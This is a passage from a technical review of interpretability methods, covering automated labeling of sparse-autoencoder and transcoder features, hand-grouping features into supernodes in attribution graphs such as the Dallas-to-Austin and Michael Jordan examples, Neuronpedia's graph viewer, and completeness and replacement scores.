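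These are good results for labels that cost a fraction of a cent each, but the tests are fairly easy. The wrong options come from other features, many of which presumably concern something quite different. The excerpts are top activations, where labels work best, whereas a feature in a graph may be firing weakly. The protocol doesn't rule out overlap between the test excerpts and the five given to the explainer, which would inflate the text score somewhat. A label that wrongly includes or omits "say" would probably go unnoticed, since a scorer would choose much the same excerpts for "capital cities" and "say a capital city". Some of the errors on description detection are likely to be harmless, though, because a graph with six "Texas" features gives the model many chances to pick a wrong label that means nearly the same as the right one.

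The evidence is mixed on how machine labels compare with human ones. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as a human's. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels when they read their graphs, but "generally found human labels to be more reliable".

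Ameisen and colleagues give no numbers for this, but the last two findings are compatible. Paulo and colleagues measured whether a label written from excerpts alone predicts when a feature fires. Someone reading a graph also knows the prompt, can see which features are connected, and wants the label to capture the feature's role there. A person may therefore have a large advantage when labeling features in a graph, despite having little when working only from excerpts. All three comparisons used explainers that are now well behind the best models, so the gap may have narrowed.

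### High scores on untrained models

A label can score well even when its feature reflects nothing the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models (open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights, which can't do anything useful with language. They labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing.

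The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's vector for each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores for the control fell almost to chance, so the test does give low scores when there is no pattern to find.

The control also suggests why the random models did so well. A random network still gives the word "return" much the same starting vector each time, and this information survives the later layers well enough for an SAE to find it. The resulting feature fires on "return", the explainer labels it "the word 'return'", and the scorer confirms the label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that features from the random models tended to fire on one token or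 a few. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random models.

So the labels for the random models may be accurate, but the result undermines the use of an average score as evidence that an SAE has found the model's learned concepts. The problem is less serious for a single node in an attribution graph, because the graph provides separate evidence of what the feature influences. Still, a score of 0.9 isn't evidence that the feature matters, and easy single-token features can raise the average for a whole graph while the abstract features in the middle of the graph remain badly labeled.

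### Labels based on effects

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test whether a label predicts when a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Its detection score is only 0.6. For such cases they propose intervention scoring. They steer the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more likely the scorer finds the label after reading the steered text:

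S = E[log P(label | steered text)] − E[log P(label | normal text)]

If the scorer gives a label a probability of 0.5% after normal text and 2% after steered text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. Strong steering can make a model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe, so scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Some features that look uninterpretable are therefore probably output features that the explainer tried to describe by the text that activates them instead of by their effect on the model's output.

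*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared labels based on top activations with labels based on outputs, testing how well each described both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. Combining the methods consistently worked best. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) found that explanations of features in image models also improved when the explainer had both the top images and the results of steering. These results support the basic idea of np_max-act-logits, although that method calculates the promoted tokens from the weights instead of finding them by experiment.

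Experiments take more computation. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, steers each feature up and down and compares 72 generated texts per feature. For a graph of 585 features, one of the sizes that Patel and colleagues work with, this would mean more than 42,000 generations. It seems more realistic to test only the few features on which an interpretation depends. Those features are worth testing this way because, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns, a label taken from top activations may describe when a feature is active rather than the direction in which it pushes the model.

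Other work keeps the usual evidence but lets the explainer revise its answer. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an agent to propose several hypotheses about a feature in Gemma-2-2B, test and refine them, and rank the results.

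### Labels without excerpts

Other researchers train models to turn internal vectors directly into words. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's decoder vector to a model's residual stream and train the model's later layers to write the feature's label. The trained model doesn't need excerpts, so labeling new features takes little compute. For Gemma 3 27B, with 12,000 training examples per layer, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 49% of well-labeled test features at layer 16 but only 20% at layer 53.

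Meng and colleagues argue that this goes beyond superficial labels that describe what excerpts have in common. That claim seems too strong, because the model learned its task from Neuronpedia labels, which other models had written from top activations. The researchers removed the weakest examples, but whatever top activations leave out is probably missing from the training data too. The low agreement in late layers is also hard to interpret, because output features are common there and excerpt-based labels for them are often wrong. When the two labels disagree, either could be wrong.

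Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in ordinary English without needing existing feature labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to write the description and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Descriptions that lead to better reconstructions receive higher rewards. The NLAs evaluated in the paper recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

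An NLA describes the model's whole state at one token, whereas an attribution graph needs a name for each of the many features active there. NLA descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king who isn't in the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that, as training continued under the standard recipe, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behavior but also gained unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims by extending the method.

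A small experiment in 2026 used NLA descriptions to label SAE features. For each of 40 features in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, an explainer wrote one label from the top five excerpts and another from NLA descriptions of the activations at the triggering tokens. A scorer then tested both labels on the excerpts ranked sixth to fifteenth. The two kinds of label scored about the same, and both were close to chance on detection and fuzzing. Because both did so badly, their similar scores are poor evidence that the methods are equally good.

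One of the features suggests what went wrong. Its top three excerpts are about Redbubble, an online marketplace for printed goods, and so is its excerpt-based label. The fourth is from a shop that sells honey, the seventh is a software release note, and the eighth is about an Indian bandit. No short label would cover all of these. The result is still surprising next to the 85.4% that Patel and colleagues report, but it comes from 40 features in one layer, so the sample may explain it as much as the labels do.

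The experiment led to a proposal for sorting features before labeling them. Input and output features keep their usual meaning, but the proposal divides the remaining features into "cross" features, which make sense only from the text on both sides of the trigger, and "obscure" ones, which show no clear pattern even then. To sort them, software would take a window of tokens from each top excerpt, turn each window into a vector e that represents its meaning, and average the similarity over all pairs:

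score = average of cos(e_i, e_j)

A high score for windows up to the trigger would indicate an input feature, and a high score for windows just after it would indicate an output feature. A cheap model could label both kinds. If only a wider window scored well, a stronger model would label the feature, and if no window did, a person would. Nobody has yet tried this method on an attribution graph. It would miss an output feature such as the "reputation" one if the words the feature promotes rarely come right after the trigger.

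## Grouping features into supernodes by hand

An attribution graph has too many parts to read even when every feature is well labeled. In the annotated Dallas graph from Gemma-2 2B, six of the 19 grouped nodes relate to Texas, and a reader following the path from "Dallas" to "Austin" doesn't need to see them separately. Analysts therefore merge such nodes into supernodes, which become the boxes in the published diagram.

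A supernode is a set of nodes that the analyst treats as one unit and gives one label. Each node is a feature at one token position, so a supernode can include a feature at one position and exclude it at another, as with feature 15589 on "Dallas" and "is".

### Why one concept takes several features

Ameisen and colleagues introduce supernodes with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which breaks off inside an acronym. Their 18-layer research model continues with "DAG", which is a single token for this model, so it must produce all three letters in one step. Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. These differences don't matter here because completing the acronym requires only the word's first letter, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The analysts therefore group them into one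 supernode, "Digital", which feeds another called "say D_", where the underscore stands for any letter.

This grouping is right for explaining the acronym but might be wrong for other questions. If we were asking how the model decides whether to capitalize "digital", the same three features would probably belong in separate supernodes.

Part of the duplication comes from how researchers train sparse networks. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes feature splitting, in which a "math" feature in a small SAE is replaced by features for "algebra", "geometry" and so on in a larger one. The missing "say 'during'" feature in Haiku is an example. A smaller transcoder would split concepts less but would also capture less of what the model computes. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to keep the large transcoder and group the split features by hand. In their view, a single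 feature often contributes only part of a component of the mechanism, and a supernode is an attempt to capture the whole component.

### Seven Copenhagen features in a row

Concepts also recur from layer to layer. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model answers "Denmark". When Ameisen and colleagues built the graph with per-layer transcoders, they found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

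The likely reason is amplification. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so information from an early layer makes up a shrinking share of it unless later layers keep boosting that information. Each per-layer transcoder models only its own layer, so every boost shows up as another feature with the same meaning. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern in SAEs and called these "pass-through" features. It also found features with no counterpart in the layer before, some of which looked like AND or OR combinations of earlier ones. An analyst would want to keep those separate, because they may mark a real step in the computation. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) traces features across consecutive layers by the cosine similarity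 of their vectors, without running any text through the model. This comparison could flag likely repeats before anyone reads an excerpt, though its results would be the same for every prompt.

A CLT removes most of this repetition during training. Since one of its features can write to every later layer, a single early feature can replace the whole chain. In the CLT graph for the same prompt, all the Copenhagen features are in layer 1, and the average path from input to output is 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 in the per-layer version. A shorter chain is also less likely to have a gap. If one feature in a seven-feature chain is missing from the graph, the analyst can't trace the path back any further.

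Supernodes are still needed with the CLT. Its graph for the Copenhagen prompt has three separate layer-1 features for the city, which someone has to group. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which sets off a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this chain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model itself works that way, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism.

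Grouping features in the per-layer graph by hand would cause a related problem. Features only influence later layers or the output, so the original graph has no loops. But if an analyst puts all the Copenhagen features in one box and all the Denmark features in another, arrows run between the boxes in both directions, and the graph no longer shows the order of events. Splitting each box into an early and a late half would restore the order but make the graph more cluttered.

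### How analysts decide what belongs together

Ameisen and colleagues have no single rule for grouping features into supernodes. They sometimes group features that fire in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar embedding effects (the input tokens that drive them), logit effects, or edges in the graph. The choice depends on which aspect matters for their claim about the mechanism.

Each criterion for grouping features gives bad groups if applied mechanically. In the Dallas diagram, both "Texas" and "say a capital" feed "say Austin". An analyst who went by outgoing edges alone could merge the two, and the diagram would no longer show that the model combines a fact about the place with a request for a capital. An analyst who went by context alone could merge features that fire on the same text but push the output in different directions.

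Whichever criterion the analyst uses, the members of a supernode should ideally also promote each other and have effects of the same sign on later nodes. A group that meets both conditions behaves somewhat like a single feature, because when one member becomes more active, the others tend to as well, and they all push each later node in the same direction.

Letting the claim guide the grouping is somewhat circular. If an analyst expects a "Texas" step and collects features until there is a "Texas" box, the box is no evidence for the step. The connections are better evidence, since a badly chosen group will often have weak or contradictory ones. Steering can also test the group as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues say the coherence of their groupings deserves evaluation, but they don't try to measure it and leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible.

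### What an arrow between supernodes means

An arrow in a supernode diagram, like an edge between two nodes, represents only direct effects. If the analyst leaves out an intermediate feature, the diagram doesn't show the influence that passes through it.

To get the weight of an arrow from supernode S to supernode T, Ameisen and colleagues add up the edges from all the members of S and then average over the members of T:

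arrow(S→T) = Σ_t [ f_t × Σ_s A′(s→t) ] / Σ_t f_t

Here s runs over the members of S and t over the members of T, and A′ holds the edge weights between individual nodes. The factor f_t is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside its own supernode.

That factor matters when members of T feed each other. Suppose "say Austin" has two members. One receives 4 from the Texas features and gets 90% of its input from outside the group. The other receives only 1 from the Texas features and gets 30% of its input from outside, because most of its input comes from the first member. A plain average would make the arrow 2.5. The weighted average is (0.9 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 3.25, which is closer to the input at the point where the outside signal enters the group. Without this weighting, a long amplification chain like the Copenhagen one would make every incoming arrow look weak.

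Under the formula, adding a member with positive edges to S always strengthens the outgoing arrow, while adding a member to T can weaken the incoming one. Group size therefore affects how important a box looks. In the acronym graph, "say D_" contains six features and "say _A" only one, so a reader who compares their arrows is partly comparing how many features the transcoder used for each.

Signs cause more trouble than size. Suppose three features have edges to a single "say Austin" feature, with weights of +3 for A, +2 for B and −4 for C. All three fire on "Dallas" and have plausible Texas labels. The analyst can draw them in several ways:

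| Treatment of the three features | Arrow to "say Austin" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C in one supernode | +1 |
| A and B in one supernode, C in its own box | +5 and −4 |
| A and B in one supernode, C left out | +5 |

The combined direct effect of the three features is +1 in every case. The single box shows that total correctly, but a reader would take it for a weak connection and miss that two strong effects almost cancel. Using absolute values would be worse because it would give the arrow a weight of 9. Two boxes show both effects. The version without C is the cleanest diagram and gives the strongest support for a Texas step, but it overstates the net effect fivefold.

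The preference for same-signed effects rules out the first treatment, but the analyst still has to choose between the other two. Someone who takes C out of the group and forgets to give it a box has followed the grouping advice and still produced a misleading circuit. This could easily happen, because features that work against the answer, like the Haiku feature that pushes against "Austin", seldom fit the analyst's explanation of how the model reaches that answer.

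Opposing features also interfere with experiments on the group. *ADAG* (2026), which automates grouping, often finds features with similar inputs but opposite effects on the output. It keeps them apart because mixing them would dilute the effect of steering. In the example, switching off all three features would lower the input to "say Austin" by 1, while switching off only A and B would lower it by 5.

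The open-source interface that Hanna and colleagues describe shows the pinned subgraph with weighted edges and lists the connections of any node the user clicks. A weak arrow between two groups can mean that the edges between their members are all small or that positive and negative edges cancel, so it helps to check the members' individual connections before relying on the arrow.

### The "Michael Jordan" supernode

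On real prompts, supernodes are less clearly separated than in the Austin example. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. The published diagram has a box called "Michael Jordan and celebrities", which includes features for Jordan, for the name "Michael" and for other famous people, as well as several that respond to both Jordan and something unrelated. The feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" is in this box.

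The interactive version of the graph lists the inputs of a later feature labeled "discussing basketball". Ignoring signs, the listed weights add up to about 1, so each is roughly a share of the feature's total input. Eleven of the inputs come from the "Michael Jordan" supernode, and Ameisen and colleagues give them these labels:

| Member's label | Layer | Edge to "discussing basketball" |
|---|---|---|
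| Michael Jordan and other famous Michaels | 4 | +0.055 |
| Jordan as a last name | 1 | +0.041 |
| Michael Jordan | 3 | +0.039 |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | +0.032 |
| Jordan noun | 1 | +0.032 |
| Jordan | 1 | +0.031 |
| polysemantic (rhythm/relax and Jordan) | 2 | +0.022 |
| Jordan or Conditioner, especially after air | 2 | +0.019 |
| polysemantic (old west + michael jordan) | 4 | +0.013 |
| famous Michaels | 1 | +0.011 |
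| polysemantic (democracy in chinese / Jordan) | 1 | +0.008 |

All eleven edges are positive and add up to 0.303, so this is a good group by the same-sign test. No single member contributes more than about a sixth of the total. An analyst looking for a single "Michael Jordan" feature would have found the one in layer 3, with a weight of 0.039, and concluded that the name has little effect.

Four of the members are mixed features, with a second, unrelated use ("Conditioner" is there because "air" comes before both "Jordan" and "conditioner"). Together they supply 0.062, about a fifth of the group's total. Leaving them out would make the label more accurate but the arrow less accurate. Including them seems the better choice, because the diagram is meant to show what reaches the basketball features on this prompt.

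The choice of which features to leave out is harder to defend. A feature labeled "famous athletes and coaches" has an edge of +0.020, larger than those of four members, and its label would fit under "Michael Jordan and celebrities", but it isn't in the group. A layer-4 feature labeled "wild west", with an edge of +0.017, is also left out, although the "old west + michael jordan" feature from the same layer is included. The excerpts for "wild west" may never mention Jordan, or they may mention him further down the list than the analyst read. Because a feature's label decides its group, any mistake in the label carries over into the diagram.

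The other supernodes in this graph follow the grouping rules less closely. The "discussing basketball" feature belongs to a supernode called "basketball discussion" and receives edges from four other members. An earlier feature with the same label has an edge of +0.201, while the other three slightly suppress it, with edges from −0.007 to −0.022, so the net effect is clearly positive. The feature's direct edge to the output "basketball" is also negative (−0.012), but its edge to "football" is more negative (−0.045), so it seems to help "basketball" mainly by suppressing the alternatives.

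The "say a sport" supernode includes a feature labeled "don't say a popular sport" but excludes one labeled "say an unpopular sport", though the two labels could well describe the same behavior. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as edges to other nodes, but a reader of the diagram sees only a box marked "say a sport". Patel and colleagues are stricter when they instruct a language model to do this task. They require it to put features that suppress X in a separate group from both X and "say X".

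None of this makes the main claim wrong. The diagram shows one path from Michael Jordan to basketball and another from "sport" to sports in general, and small errors in assigning features to supernodes wouldn't change that. But the "Michael Jordan" supernode hides how the model recognizes him. Some of its features respond to a single name and others to the full name, which looks like at least two stages of processing. Anyone studying how the model identifies people would have to examine these features separately.

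### Sorting the addition features

For small-number addition, analysts could group features by their operand plots instead of by labels guessed from excerpts. Ameisen and colleagues used the plots to build a two-axis taxonomy of features by hand.

One way to group the features is by their role in the computation. "Add function" features respond to a property of one of the numbers, such as ending in 9, and appear as horizontal or vertical stripes on the plot. "Lookup table" features respond only when each number meets a condition, such as one ending in 6 and the other in 9, and appear as points or grids. "Sum" features respond to a property of the total and appear as diagonals. The researchers also have a class for features that fire on most addition prompts and a miscellaneous class for unusual hybrids, which tend to have less influence on the answer.

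The other axis is the kind of condition a feature responds to. A feature may respond to a number's last digit, an exact range, or a fuzzy range from 2 to 50 wide. It may depend on the number itself or only on its remainder after division by 10 or 100 (less often by 2, 5, 25 or 50). A few features respond to written patterns, such as numbers that start with 51.

The diagram for 36+59 needs both axes. Along one path, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a lookup feature and then to "sum ends in 5". Along other paths, rough sizes such as "about 36" and "about 60" lead to "sum is about 92". The model combines the two kinds of information to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

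If the analysts had grouped features by role alone, all the sum features would be in one box and the diagram would not show the separate paths. Grouping by condition alone would have kept the paths but merged the steps along each one. So even with near-perfect knowledge of the features, the right supernodes depend on what the diagram is meant to explain. Some boxes are also more varied than their names suggest, since the features in the low-precision ones differ in precision.

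Ameisen and colleagues infer from this that, when they study ordinary language elsewhere in their work, they are probably lumping together features with specialized roles at different depths under broad names such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request".

That is a reason to use finer groups. But 2,931 features are prominent in the 18-layer model on two-digit addition alone, and for a question about law or medicine, a box for every distinct role could make the diagram as hard to read as the original graph.

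### Early attempts to automate the grouping

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically before grouping them by hand, using either the features' decoder vectors or the graph's adjacency matrix (the table of all edge weights). They report that no automated method covered the range of groupings they needed to illustrate their claims. They give no scores or examples, so it isn't clear how close the methods came.

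The case studies suggest why both would struggle. A feature's decoder vectors are the same on every prompt, so clustering on them yields the same groups whether the prompt is about an acronym or about spelling. It would also be unlikely to group the "Michael Jordan" features, some of which have unrelated second uses. The adjacency matrix is specific to the prompt, which helps, and clustering on it would probably group the three "Digital" features because they feed the same nodes. But this method would have trouble grouping the features in an amplification chain. The first Copenhagen feature gets its input from the token and the seventh gets it mostly from the sixth, so their edges are quite different even though an analyst would give them the same label.

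A deeper difficulty is that analysts switch criteria from one claim to the next. A clustering method with a fixed measure of similarity can't do that, however good the measure. Newer methods instead cluster features by their measured behavior or use a language model to judge the labels.

It is also hard to tell whether a new method is better than the old ones. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its supernodes with matched random groups, on the grounds that the field has no standard clustering method to use as a baseline. Random groups are easy to beat. Hand-made groups would be a more demanding comparison, but nobody has established that they are correct.

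Ameisen and colleagues call their manual grouping labor-intensive and think it probably loses information. They would prefer a hierarchical transcoder with both general and specific features, so that an analyst could choose a level of detail instead of building one by hand. "Matryoshka" SAEs, which other researchers have proposed, are a step in that direction. A hierarchy could supply a ready-made "Digital" feature that covers every case and context. It would help less with the "Michael Jordan and celebrities" supernode, because those features have little in common apart from what they do on this one prompt.

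## Graph interfaces and the choice of which nodes to show

Before grouping nodes, analysts have to decide which ones to look at. A pruned graph may have several hundred, and a published diagram seldom has room for more than a few dozen. Analysts make this choice in an interactive viewer, whose layout and default settings affect what they notice first.

Ameisen and colleagues built the viewer for their own research and released a simplified version with the March 2025 papers. The internal version has analysis tools that they removed for the public and a rearrangeable grid of panels that can show thousands of features. Outside readers check the published circuits with fewer tools than the researchers had when drawing them. Neuronpedia has hosted a public version since Anthropic released the method as open source in May 2025.

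### A session with the Dallas graph

On Neuronpedia, the user types a prompt, clicks "Generate Graph", and sees the graph a few seconds later. Hanna and colleagues describe the viewer's four panes.

The largest pane shows the whole pruned graph. Each column is a token position and each row is a layer, with the prompt at the bottom and the candidate next tokens at the top. In the Dallas graph, the Texas features are in the column above "Dallas" and the output features are in the column above the final "is".

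If the user clicks "Austin" at the top, a second pane lists the nodes that contribute most to it. Clicking one of these nodes selects it, and the list changes to show its inputs and the nodes it affects. A third pane shows evidence about the selected feature, including its top activations and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The user can then click "Edit" and write a label.

The fourth pane holds the subgraph. Clicking a node while holding Ctrl (Cmd on a Mac) pins it there. Holding G and clicking several nodes merges them into a supernode, which the analyst can name by clicking the label below it. The web address stores all these choices, so anyone who opens the link sees the analyst's interpretation along with the graph.

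Once the subgraph has at least one node, the user can click "Steer" to adjust its features and see how the model's output changes. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrated this on the Dallas prompt. Steering negatively on the "capital" supernode changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Doing the same to the "Texas" supernode gave "Albany", the capital of New York. Users can also steer with features that aren't in the graph, and adding a California feature changed the answer to "Sacramento". With steering next to the graph, users can easily test a hypothesis, but they can just as easily keep adjusting the strength until the answer they expect appears.

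### What the tools can do now

The hosted version launched with a single model, Gemma-2-2B, and one set of per-layer transcoders. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, report that the circuit-tracer library now works with any model in Transformers, a widely used model library, if the user writes a short mapping for it. Version 0.5.0 of the circuit-tracer library, by Hanna and colleagues, lists ready-made transcoders for models as large as Gemma-3 27B. Users can also trace something other than a single output, such as the difference between two tokens' scores, which would suit a question like why the model preferred "Austin" to "Houston".

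Neuronpedia's November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, lets users switch a Gemma-2-2B prompt between a graph built with per-layer transcoders and one built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). This helps them judge how far to trust a reading, because a step that appears in only one of the two graphs may be an artifact of the transcoder.

The other addition is attention features, which appear as triangles in the graphs that Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The graphs are based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. Selecting a triangle shows which pairs of features led one position to attend to another, information that ordinary attribution graphs can't show. Neuronpedia released these graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in April 2026, the date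 that the menu on its *Interpretability Explorer* gives for the latest circuit-tracer update.

### Working backward from the output

Analysts usually start at the output and follow the strongest edge back to an earlier feature. They read that feature, pin it if it seems to matter, and repeat until they reach a word in the prompt. This is a sensible way to search a large graph because it skips everything that has no path to the output, but it finds some mechanisms much more easily than others.

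Following only the strongest edge at each step tends to miss influence that is spread over many weak edges. In the "Michael Jordan" graph, one earlier basketball feature has a much larger edge to "discussing basketball" than any single "Michael Jordan" feature, but the eleven "Michael Jordan" features together outweigh it. An analyst using this method could click through several basketball features and never notice how much the name contributes.

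The route also can't lead to an inactive feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features in Haiku. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph leaves them out, even though their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers. They found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

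Attention causes a failure that is harder to notice than an error node, because the path looks complete. The researchers asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Tracing back from the answer "B" leads to a feature that fires on the text after "(B)", and to the letter itself. This path runs unbroken to the prompt, but it doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Intervention experiments showed that three "correct answer" features are crucial, and these probably work by directing attention to the right option.

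### How the display shapes the reading

When the user hovers over a feature on Neuronpedia, its machine-written label appears before any of the evidence. This saves a lot of time, but the user then reads the excerpts already knowing what they are supposed to have in common. The labels can also change, so someone who reopened an old graph after Lin introduced the new default labels could have found different names on the same nodes. Users can now download a graph with its labels, which at least preserves what the analyst saw.

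The ranking of nodes has a large effect too, because it determines which ones survive pruning. To calculate it, the software takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's inputs so that they add up to 1. The resulting table, A, gives each node's share of the direct input to every other node. Adding up paths of all lengths gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and I is the identity matrix. A node's influence is its value in B for each candidate output, averaged according to the output's probability.

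Influence works reasonably well as a measure of importance. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature individually in the graphs for 20 prompts. Influence predicted the change in the model's output best, followed by direct edges to the output and then activation strength.

But the ranking uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a node helps or hurts the answer. In the supernode example, the three invented Texas features have edges of +3, +2 and −4 to "say Austin". The third ranks first, with 4/9 of the total absolute weight, although it works against the answer. The ranking also averages over outputs. In the Dallas graph made by Birardi and Paulo, "Austin" has a probability of only 30%, so some highly ranked nodes may mainly support other words.

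The pruning slider then sets how many of the top-ranked nodes the graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues give an example for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which their 18-layer model completes with "SG". Completeness, in the last column, is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still accounts for.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
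| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The losses grow steadily with no obvious cutoff, so the default is a compromise between coverage and legibility. An analyst who works at 0.7 sees half as many nodes as one who works at 0.8 and may never know that the others exist.

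Shared links include this choice. In the paper by Hanna and colleagues, the link to the annotated Dallas graph sets the pruning threshold to 0.6, well below the default. A visitor therefore starts with a sparse graph in which the chosen nodes stand out, though the analyst may have used a different threshold while working.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence the features account for. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them, completeness looks at the inputs to each node, and replacement looks at whole paths from the prompt to the output. In symbols,

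completeness = Σ w_n (1 − e_n) / Σ w_n

replacement = T / (T + E)

Here w_n is the influence of node n on the output, and e_n is the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes. T is the total influence of the prompt tokens on the output, and E is the total influence of the error nodes.

Suppose the output "Austin" gets 50% of its input from a Texas feature, 30% from a capital feature and 20% from an error node. Each feature gets 75% of its own input from the prompt and 25% from errors. The output has a weight of 1 and the two features have a combined weight of 0.8, so completeness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 = 0.78. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. Replacement is lower because a path counts only if every step goes through features, whereas completeness counts each step separately.

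The same formulas work for an analyst's selection of nodes, with one change. *The Circuits Research Landscape* explains that when software removes a node, it adds that node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. If the analyst in the example leaves out the capital feature, completeness falls to 0.58 and replacement to 0.38. The whole drop comes from the analyst's choice, because the transcoder has not changed.

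For the human-annotated Dallas subgraph, Birardi and Paulo report a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The selected nodes therefore explain most of the immediate input to the important nodes in the subgraph, but less than a third of the influence along full paths from the prompt to the answer. Much of this gap could arise because losses compound along a path. If every step kept 70% of the influence, three steps would keep 0.7³, or about 34%.

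Birardi and Paulo describe this subgraph as 21 features in five supernodes, but elsewhere they count 22. The graph's web address lists 22 feature nodes, two of which are the same feature (15589 in layer 20) at different positions, so there are only 21 distinct features. Only 19 of the nodes belong to the five supernodes, and the other three are not grouped.

Some of what is missing from a subgraph was already in error nodes before the analyst selected anything. Neuronpedia now shows scores for both the full graph and the subgraph, and the difference between them shows how much is lost through the selection. Birardi and Paulo give only the subgraph's scores.

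The scores also depend on the type of transcoder. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The feature numbers in the human Dallas graph match Neuronpedia's per-layer transcoders, while Birardi and Paulo's automated subgraph, which scores 0.83 and 0.53, comes from a CLT. Some of the automated method's advantage on these scores therefore probably comes from the transcoder. Comparisons between prompts are also risky, since *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both scores rose as conversations got longer.

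### The "boring" nodes

Ameisen and colleagues measure the completeness of their pruned graphs. They chose not to measure whether their published diagrams are sufficient to explain the output, because they often intentionally leave out "boring" but necessary features. In an addition prompt, for instance, some features indicate only that "this is a math problem". A low sufficiency score would partly reflect these omissions, which make the diagram readable.

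Experiments by Birardi and Paulo support this reasoning. When they amplified the most influential features in a graph about the founder of Facebook, the model produced generic question-answering text instead of "Mark Zuckerberg". They also tested whether amplifying features from the Dallas graph could make the model answer "Austin" when the prompt concerned another state's capital. Amplifying the features selected by a human worked in 26% of attempts, compared with 6% for the 21 most influential features. The most influential nodes evidently don't always determine the particular answer, so an analyst who tried to maximize the scores could end up with a worse diagram.

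That is a good reason not to optimize the scores, but a weaker reason to omit them. Without a score, a reader can't tell whether a diagram covers most of the computation or a tenth of it, or whether a node such as the feature that suppresses "Austin" might have been dropped because it was uninteresting or because it didn't fit the analyst's explanation.

Which nodes are boring also depends on the question. The addition prompts begin with "calc:" because the 18-layer model does much better with it. The features that carry this context may add nothing to an account of how the model combines 6 and 9, but they matter a great deal to someone asking when the model will add at all, and whether it would do so if "36+59" appeared in a product code.

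Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking at a family of related prompts and excluding the features active on all of them. This would make the omissions less arbitrary, but they would still depend on which prompts were chosen. If every prompt asked for the capital of the state containing some city, "capital" and "say a capital" features could be active on all of them. The rule would then remove half of the two-step explanation shown in the Dallas graph.

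## Testing labeled groups by intervention

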